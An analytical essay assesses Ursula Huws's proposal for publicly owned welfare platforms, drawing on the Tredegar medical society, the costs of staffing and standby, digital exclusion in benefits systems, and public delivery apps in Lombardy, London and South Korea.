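Huws sees local schemes as prefigurative projects, small working examples of institutions that their founders want across society. Her main precedent is the Tredegar Workmen's Medical Aid Society in south Wales, which inspired Aneurin Bevan when he created the National Health Service (NHS).

In the 19th century, the Tredegar Iron and Coal Company deducted money from its workers' pay for a doctor whom only the company could appoint or dismiss. Thompson (2018) explains in *NHS was not solely modelled on a Welsh workmen's medical society* that workers across south Wales took over schemes like this, put the doctors on salaries and spent any surplus on more services. Members of the Tredegar society paid a fixed share of their earnings, originally 1¾ old pence in the pound, or about 0.7% (gwallter, *Remembering Walter Conway*). By the 1920s the society's staff included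 a surgeon, five doctors, a dentist, a nurse, a physiotherapist and two pharmacists, and members could get hospital care for another four pence a week. Huws adds that the society kept treating unemployed people who could not pay, and that by the mid-1940s it covered 22,800 of the town's 24,000 inhabitants.

The example shows that a town can run a good service before the state does. But the service was not built from below as fully as Huws suggests. The workers took over a service their employer had set up, and according to Thompson the ironmasters had introduced two of its most admired features, treatment for wives and children and higher contributions from better-paid workers. Company nominees still sat on the committee alongside the elected workers. A closer modern equivalent might be a town taking over an existing delivery platform.

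Tredegar also had a reliable income from wages, which Huws's platforms lack. Even that income was vulnerable, because a single industry dominated the town. When pits closed between the wars, contributions fell but people were no less ill. A national service can move money from prosperous towns to depressed ones, which no local society can do.

Bevan rejected the local model. When the society asked for a role in the NHS, he replied that "by your very efficiency you have brought about your own cessation". Thompson lists other influences on the NHS, including council-run hospitals and a state medical service in the Scottish Highlands. The Tredegar example supports Huws's view that institutions can begin locally, but extending free health care to everyone required Parliament. In 2023, Huws accepted that governments would have to act from above to curb the largest companies.

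### Who owns the software, and who pays?

In her two articles and the interview, Huws does not say who would own a public platform's software, data or servers, or who would pay to build the platform. A council that rented its software from a company might end up paying a fee on every visit, much as customers do now, and would find it hard to leave if the company held the records. Those records would show when frail people are alone at home and which workers customers had complained about.

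Suppose that people in a town spend £10 million a year through private platforms. At the 20–25% commission Huws cites, the platforms take £2–2.5 million. A public platform could not save all of this, because it would still have to pay for software, customer support, background checks and insurance. If these cost £1 million a year, the town would need to put £4–5 million through the platform to cover them from the commission it avoided, and a small town might never reach that volume.

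The 20–25% commission is not all profit. Uber and Deliveroo both lost money for years while charging it. A council could skip some of their spending, such as advertising and expansion into new cities, but it still might not be able to put the whole commission to other uses.

The New Economics Foundation's *Will apps help carers find decent work* (2018) had already cited Helen Hester's argument that publicly owned care platforms would let councils and the NHS avoid high commissions. But the foundation also put the UK's funding gap in social care at £2.5 billion and warned that cooperative platforms could not fix such problems by themselves. Avoiding a 25% commission would close that gap only if public bodies were already spending £10 billion a year through commercial platforms and the replacement cost nothing to run.

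Dan Hind (2019) addressed the question of ownership in *The British Digital Cooperative*, a year before Huws's book came out. He proposed that Parliament set up a national public cooperative to build digital infrastructure, with every citizen and resident as a member. Its staff would elect a quarter of the executive board after the first year. Residents chosen by lot would oversee it, serving one-year terms and working one day a week at the living wage. Every four years, a separate assembly of 100 people, also chosen by lot, would rewrite its instructions and appoint the chief executive.

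Hind's cooperative would adapt free software where it could and work from local centres in severely deprived areas. Its money would come from a grant from Labour's then-proposed investment fund, the National Transformation Fund, and possibly from a charge on broadband and mobile access. Hind does not say how large the grant should be, and Labour lost the election it needed to win to create the fund.

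Hind was mostly thinking about social media, messaging, online payments and a public rival to Amazon. He wanted a national institution because a public network has to be large to compete with Facebook. Huws's services don't need that scale, since a care worker in Bristol can't look after someone in Leeds. But software costs about the same to write for one town as for a hundred, so it would be wasteful for every council to commission its own. The two proposals could therefore be combined, with a national body writing the software and local platforms deciding how to use it.

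The Government Digital Service is now a possible candidate for part of that job in Britain. Its remit expanded to include local government for the first time in January 2025, according to its *Sourcing the stack for local government technology* (2025). However, it is the digital arm of a central government department and has none of the citizens' assemblies that Hind wanted.

### On-demand services and secure jobs

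In The Progressive Post, Huws promises workers job security. This is in tension with her claim that public services could save money by working "on a just-in-time rather than a just-in-case basis", which means delivering them only when people need them.

A care service might need 10 workers on average and 14 at its busiest. If the council guarantees shifts for all 14, an average of four are on standby, so 29% of the hours it pays for are standby. Each hour of care then costs 40% more in wages than it would without standby. If the council pays only for hours worked, roughly as private platforms already do, it avoids this cost, but the workers bear it instead. Someone available for 35 hours a week is paid for 25 on average. At £14 an hour, she earns £350 instead of £490, and even the £350 isn't guaranteed.

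The worker spends two and a half hours on the £60 visit, including travel. With guaranteed shifts, the platform has to pay for three and a half hours for every two and a half it uses, which raises the wages for the visit from £35 to £49. That leaves £11 for holiday pay, pensions, taxes, training and the platform itself, which is almost certainly too little.

The council could still save some money if workers had secure contracts. The platform could cancel visits that nobody needs that day and plan shorter routes between the others, and over time the council could employ fewer people for the same amount of useful care. But the council could save the cost of waiting time only by passing it to the workers, and in emergency childcare, workers spend most of their time waiting.

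Huws's best reply would be to propose pooling demand across services. Home care is busiest in the morning and evening, meals peak around noon, and many hospital trips fall in between. Suppose a second service also needs 10 workers on average and 14 at its peak, but peaks at a different time of day. If the two together never need more than 22 workers, standby falls to 9% of paid hours, and wages for the £60 visit fall to £38.50. Pooling saves nothing if both peaks come at the same time, because the services then need 28 workers.

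Pooling also helps with random surges, such as several people falling on the same afternoon. If surges in different places are unrelated and of similar size, the number of spare workers needed grows only with the square root of the number of services. Four care services that would each need four spare workers on their own would need about eight between them. With an average of 40 people at work across the four services, about 17% of the workforce would be on standby. Neighbouring towns could share care workers without retraining them, although the workers would travel further. Sharing would not help with the morning rush, which happens everywhere at once, and would help little in a flu outbreak.

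Sharing staff between services requires more of the workers. A care worker can deliver a meal, but a delivery driver can't give intimate care without training and background checks. Staff who switch between jobs would also lose some of the "clear occupational identities" that Huws lists among the features of the old employment model. She thinks it a mistake simply to demand that model back, but the public-sector unions she wants to involve may be less willing to give it up.

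The platform could also give staff on standby tasks that don't have to be done at a set time. Between calls, the four spare care workers could do someone's shopping, visit a lonely neighbour or take the bakery's leftover bread to a food bank, as long as they could stop when an urgent request came in.

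## Responses to the book and public platforms in practice, 2021 to 2026

Huws offered the book as a starting point for discussion, but it has had little published response. Only two signed reviews are easy to find, both in academic journals and both broadly favourable. The more useful evidence comes from researchers who have studied what goes wrong when governments move welfare online, and from cities and cooperatives that have run their own platforms. Nothing suggests that any of them took the idea from Huws.

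### Two reviews and a translation

Cangiani (2023), in *Review of Ursula Huws, Reinventing the Welfare State* (Forum for Social Economics), praises Huws for drawing on both field research and history, and for linking the labour market to the welfare system throughout. He sees the use of platform technology to rebuild welfare services as a "strategic question", and stresses that Huws wants to combine citizens' own initiatives with public policy.

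The other review, Sarlo's (2024) *É possível pensar novas bases para o Estado de bem-estar social*, covers the Brazilian edition of Huws's book. The University of Campinas press published this edition in 2022, in Cynthia Costa's translation, as part of a series on the crisis of democracy and the rise of the authoritarian right. Sarlo welcomes the book's practical proposals but is more critical of it than Cangiani is.

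Sarlo's main objection is to chapter 8, where Huws suggests that public services could work with commercial platforms, for example by integrating companies like Uber with other transport. Sarlo thinks this risks repeating the neoliberal habit of treating business as part of the solution, as if the companies' interests did not conflict with public welfare. She has a point, because a town that scraps a quiet evening bus and pays Uber to take the passengers home may save money at first, but Uber can ask for more once the bus and its drivers have gone.

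Sarlo reasonably wants more evidence that the shortage of time for housework is connected with the growth of platforms. She also finds the book very European, since insecure work without a proper contract has always been common in Brazil, though it may look new in Britain. She detects some nostalgia for the postwar decades, although she accepts that Huws wants to recover the principles of that period and not its institutions.

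### Huws on public ownership in 2023

In spring 2023, Huws wrote about public ownership again in a magazine article. She starts with an August 2022 poll for the campaign group We Own It, in which 69% of people wanted publicly owned water and 66% publicly owned energy. She then asks what kind of public ownership would be best, and argues that the old nationalised companies would be difficult to put back together and to make accountable to local people. The article does not restate her platform plan.

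Most of her examples are small and local. Radical doctors opened a health centre in Peckham, south London, in 1928, where 950 families paid a shilling a week for check-ups, nutritional advice and exercise. More recent examples include Preston, whose council encourages worker cooperatives and municipal ownership, and Outlandish, a software cooperative. She treats digital platforms mainly as companies for cities and workers to challenge, such as Airbnb and Uber. Huws still wants socialists to take over the largest industries, but asks them meanwhile to "pay attention to what is going on in the foothills".

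This is more a change of emphasis than of mind, since she already favoured local solutions in the book's preface. One of her historical examples also shows a useful alternative to building a new platform. In the 19th century, Joseph Chamberlain's council in Birmingham bought the city's private gas suppliers and merged them. It acquired their customers along with their pipes, whereas a council that launches a new app starts without customers.

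### Exclusion and surveillance

The most serious challenge to Huws's idea comes from research on the digital systems that governments already use to run benefits. Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned after visiting Britain in 2018 that its welfare state was disappearing "behind a webpage and an algorithm". In October 2019, he told the UN General Assembly that governments in many countries were using digital systems to monitor, target and punish people who claimed benefits. He thought governments should use technology to raise poor people's living standards, instead of concentrating on fraud and savings.

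*Food poverty and digital power* (Jaspars, Houamed and Lim, 2026), a study from SOAS University of London, shows in detail how people are shut out. The researchers carried out 64 interviews and 30 shorter discussions in Birmingham, Gateshead, Hartlepool and two London boroughs, and spent several weeks observing food banks and community centres in London. They chose places and groups with severe hardship, so their results explain how exclusion happens but not how common it is.

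Some people could not afford a device or an internet connection. Others had a phone but struggled to complete long forms on a small screen. An application may also require scanned identity documents and an email account to receive a code. When software decides who is eligible, people find it difficult or impossible to challenge the result. Much of the work of helping people with these problems has passed to food banks and community groups, which Jaspars and colleagues consider ill-equipped to do it consistently.

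These systems differ from what Huws proposed. Universal Credit determines how much money a person gets, and the government saves whenever it pays less. Huws's platform would send someone a care worker or a meal, and a council gains nothing from sending the wrong one. But a council short of money has the same reason as a benefits office to refuse people free care. If software made that decision, a public platform could share the worst fault of the existing systems. People could also struggle to use the platform. A staffed telephone line would help those without a smartphone, though the council would have to pay for it out of the money it hoped to save on commission.

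Huws suggests that shops could use a platform to send leftover food to food banks. Such apps already exist, and Jaspars and colleagues argue that supermarkets benefit from them while charitable food becomes a permanent part of the welfare system. A faster app would reduce waste, but it wouldn't give anybody the money to buy their own food. Huws proposed a basic income and better pay for that purpose, but a council could easily adopt the app without them.

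Local control does not remove these problems. Bennett and Meers (2025), in *Devolving digitalisation*, examine the emergency payments and other support that British councils administer. England alone has 317 local authorities, each with its own approach and capacity. They usually buy technology separately, which weakens their bargaining power, and some become locked in to one supplier. Bennett and Meers also cite the legal scholar Jennifer Raso's argument that online systems turn people with rights into "perpetual applicants", who must keep proving that they qualify.

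Some Dutch local authorities, which are responsible for detecting welfare fraud, used a system called SyRI that combined government records to identify people who might be cheating. A court stopped it in 2020 for violating the right to privacy. A British council could be tempted to do something similar with a public platform. If a woman who gets free care also pays for two hours of cleaning a week, the council might take this as a sign that she can afford to pay for the care. To prevent this, the council would need a firm rule against sharing purchase records with the officials who assess need.

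### Care platforms in Lombardy

Care is also harder to organise through a platform than taxi rides are. In *Plat-Firming Welfare*, Arcidiacono, Pais and Zandonai (2022) compared five local welfare platforms in Lombardy, the region around Milan. The platforms met resistance inside the organisations that had to use them, and they had to adapt to the nature of care work.

Arcidiacono and colleagues call the results "quasi-platforms". Collaboration changed the roles of care workers and users, and the platforms moved away from top-down management of local welfare. The researchers do not regard this as a failure to copy commercial platforms. Their findings support Huws's belief that the technology can serve other purposes, but count against the idea that a council could take Uber's model and simply replace the drivers with care workers. The study covers only five cases, all from one of Italy's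 richest regions, so it cannot establish whether platforms make care cheaper or jobs better.

### Wings, a courier cooperative in London

Wings began as a cooperative in Islington, north London, owned by cycle couriers who delivered restaurant meals. In the undated *Interview with Wings, ethical delivery cooperative*, Dent asked two members how the cooperative worked. They had wanted to write their own software but found this too expensive, so they used CoopCycle, a system built by a federation of courier cooperatives. They thought it was a reasonable imitation of Deliveroo's system.

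CoopCycle partly solves the problem of who should write the software. Cooperatives share it, improve it together and pay little to join. But only cooperatives can use it, so a council that wanted it would probably have to work through a cooperative.

The software did not bring in customers. Wings had to match the prices of companies that could spend heavily on advertising, while it relied on leaflets and local goodwill. Its members told Dent they needed "cash and customers", and that margins were so thin that they would have to make thousands of deliveries a week. They hoped to have 100 people in secure jobs within three years.

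Some invented figures show why they needed so many deliveries. If 100 riders each worked 30 hours a week at £13 an hour, wages would total £39,000 a week. If each delivery left £5 for wages, Wings would need 7,800 deliveries a week, or 2.6 for every hour of paid work. A cooperative that guarantees an hourly wage also has to pay riders when there are few orders. The interview doesn't give actual wages or order numbers, or establish whether Wings reached its target or is still trading.

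Wings also delivered for food banks under an arrangement with the council. Its members believed that Deliveroo would not want such work, because it depended too much on local circumstances. The council was the only customer Wings had to persuade for this work, and it cared about more than price.

### South Korea's public delivery apps

South Korea has tried public platforms on a much larger scale. Restaurants there complained about the commissions on the two dominant delivery apps, Baemin and Coupang Eats, which can reach 7.8% of an order. In 2020, local governments began launching cheaper apps or supporting private ones. There are now 12, according to *Korea's public delivery apps struggle to turn low fees into lasting loyalty* (Park, 2026). Baemin and Coupang Eats still have about 93% of the market.

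The table combines commission figures from Park with monthly user counts from 변 (2026), in *배민·쿠팡이츠 양강 구도 속 공공배달 앱 성장 정체…경쟁 활성화 방안은?*. Only Baedal Teukgeup, which belongs to Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, is fully public. Shinhan Bank owns Ttaenggyeoyo, which Seoul's city government adopted for its own scheme in 2025. Mukkebi is also a partnership between a private company and local governments.

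| App | Commission | Users, July 2025 | Users, July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baedal Teukgeup | 0–2% | 481,000 | 280,000 | −41.8% |
| Ttaenggyeoyo | about 1.5–2% | 2,389,000 | 2,384,000 | −0.2% |
| Mukkebi | about 1.5–2% | 509,000 | 495,000 | −2.6% |
| Baemin | up to 7.8% | 23,128,000 | 24,693,000 | +6.8% |
| Coupang Eats | up to 7.8% | 11,461,000 | 13,852,000 | +20.9% |

Ttaenggyeoyo and Mukkebi both gained users and then lost them over these 12 months, ending about where they started. Ttaenggyeoyo reached 3.55 million users in December 2025 and then lost a third of them.

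Discount coupons explain much of the rise. In 2025, the national government set aside 65 billion won, about $47 million, for people who ordered through the public apps. 류 (2026) reports in *공공배달앱 650억 써도 고객 이탈…2배 추가 지원하면 통할까* that payments between 10 June and 24 September reached 345 billion won, more than three times as much as a year earlier. By September 2026, after the money had run out, the main public apps had over 30% fewer users than in October 2025.

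The coupons were an expensive way to help restaurants. Even if restaurants would otherwise have paid the full 7.8% commission on every order, and the public apps charged nothing, it would have taken about 833 billion won of orders to save them 65 billion won. The apps handled well under half of that in those 15 weeks, including orders that people would have placed anyway. The coupons did save diners money, but that was not the reason for having public apps.

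Some city apps were too small to save restaurants much. The app in Gunsan, a west coast city, handled orders worth 9.06 billion won in 2021 but only 5.2 billion in 2025. At the 2025 level, Gunsan's restaurants save at most about 400 million won a year. Busan spent 4.4 billion won developing an app that closed in 2024 after two years. Gunsan's restaurants would take almost 11 years to save that much, before counting the cost of running the app.

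### Why diners went back to the private apps

The public apps' low commission benefits the restaurant, but the diner chooses which app to use. On an order of 20,000 won, a restaurant pays 1,560 won at 7.8% and 400 won at 2%. The diner gains from the 1,160 won difference only if the restaurant lowers its price. If a private app waives a delivery fee of 3,000 won, ordering through it is cheaper for the diner even if the restaurant passes on the whole saving from the lower commission.

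The private companies compete in this way. 변 (2026) reports in *배민·쿠팡이츠, 과징금 변수에 여름 배달 시장 격돌…심야까지 전선 확장* that they offered free delivery, large discounts and late-night service in the summer of 2026. They also have more restaurants and more reliable delivery. Park reports that the public apps have less to invest in such things because they have to keep their fees low. With fewer diners, the public apps attract fewer restaurants, which puts off more diners.

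Poor service may not be the whole explanation, however. In November 2026, South Korea's competition regulator announced provisional fines of 631.9 billion won on Coupang and the company behind Baemin after finding that they had abused their dominance of the food delivery market, among other violations (Korea Pro, *KFTC fines against Baemin and Coupang expose Seoul’s platform policy dilemma*, 2026). If the finding is upheld, the public apps were competing on unfair terms. The fines are nearly ten times the 2025 coupon budget, and stricter enforcement might help restaurants more than another round of discounts.

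Gyeonggi's experience is most relevant to the meals that Huws hoped to sell to paying customers, since a British council would face similar difficulty competing with Deliveroo and Uber Eats. It is much less relevant to home care for people the council has assessed as needing it. The council already pays for that care and can decide which platform organises it, so it does not have to win over each resident with coupons. Hospital transport is similar. A public platform would have a better chance if it began with services that public bodies already buy and added paying customers later.

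The Korean government is still competing for diners and wants to raise the public apps' combined market share to between 15% and 20%. It has proposed spending 124 billion won in 2027, almost twice the 2025 coupon budget. 류 writes that the government would concentrate the money on some of the 12 apps and is considering loyalty points, incentives for popular restaurants and easier payment. President Lee Jae Myung, who introduced Baedal Teukgeup when he was governor of Gyeonggi, now says integrating the apps' management matters more than funding them. Integration would probably take some control away from the cities.

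None of these accounts gives the riders' pay. The campaign for public apps in South Korea has mostly been about the commission restaurants pay, whereas Huws wanted public platforms to provide decent jobs as well. A low commission does not by itself help riders, and it leaves the platform little money to improve their conditions.

현 (2026) reports in *정부, 배달대행 4사 묶어 '상생배달망' 구축 추진* that the government is also discussing a plan to combine the dispatch networks of four delivery agencies. The agencies would share orders from the public apps to reduce rider shortages and service gaps. Pooling could also shorten riders' waits between orders, but whether this raises their earnings would depend on what the agencies pay per delivery.
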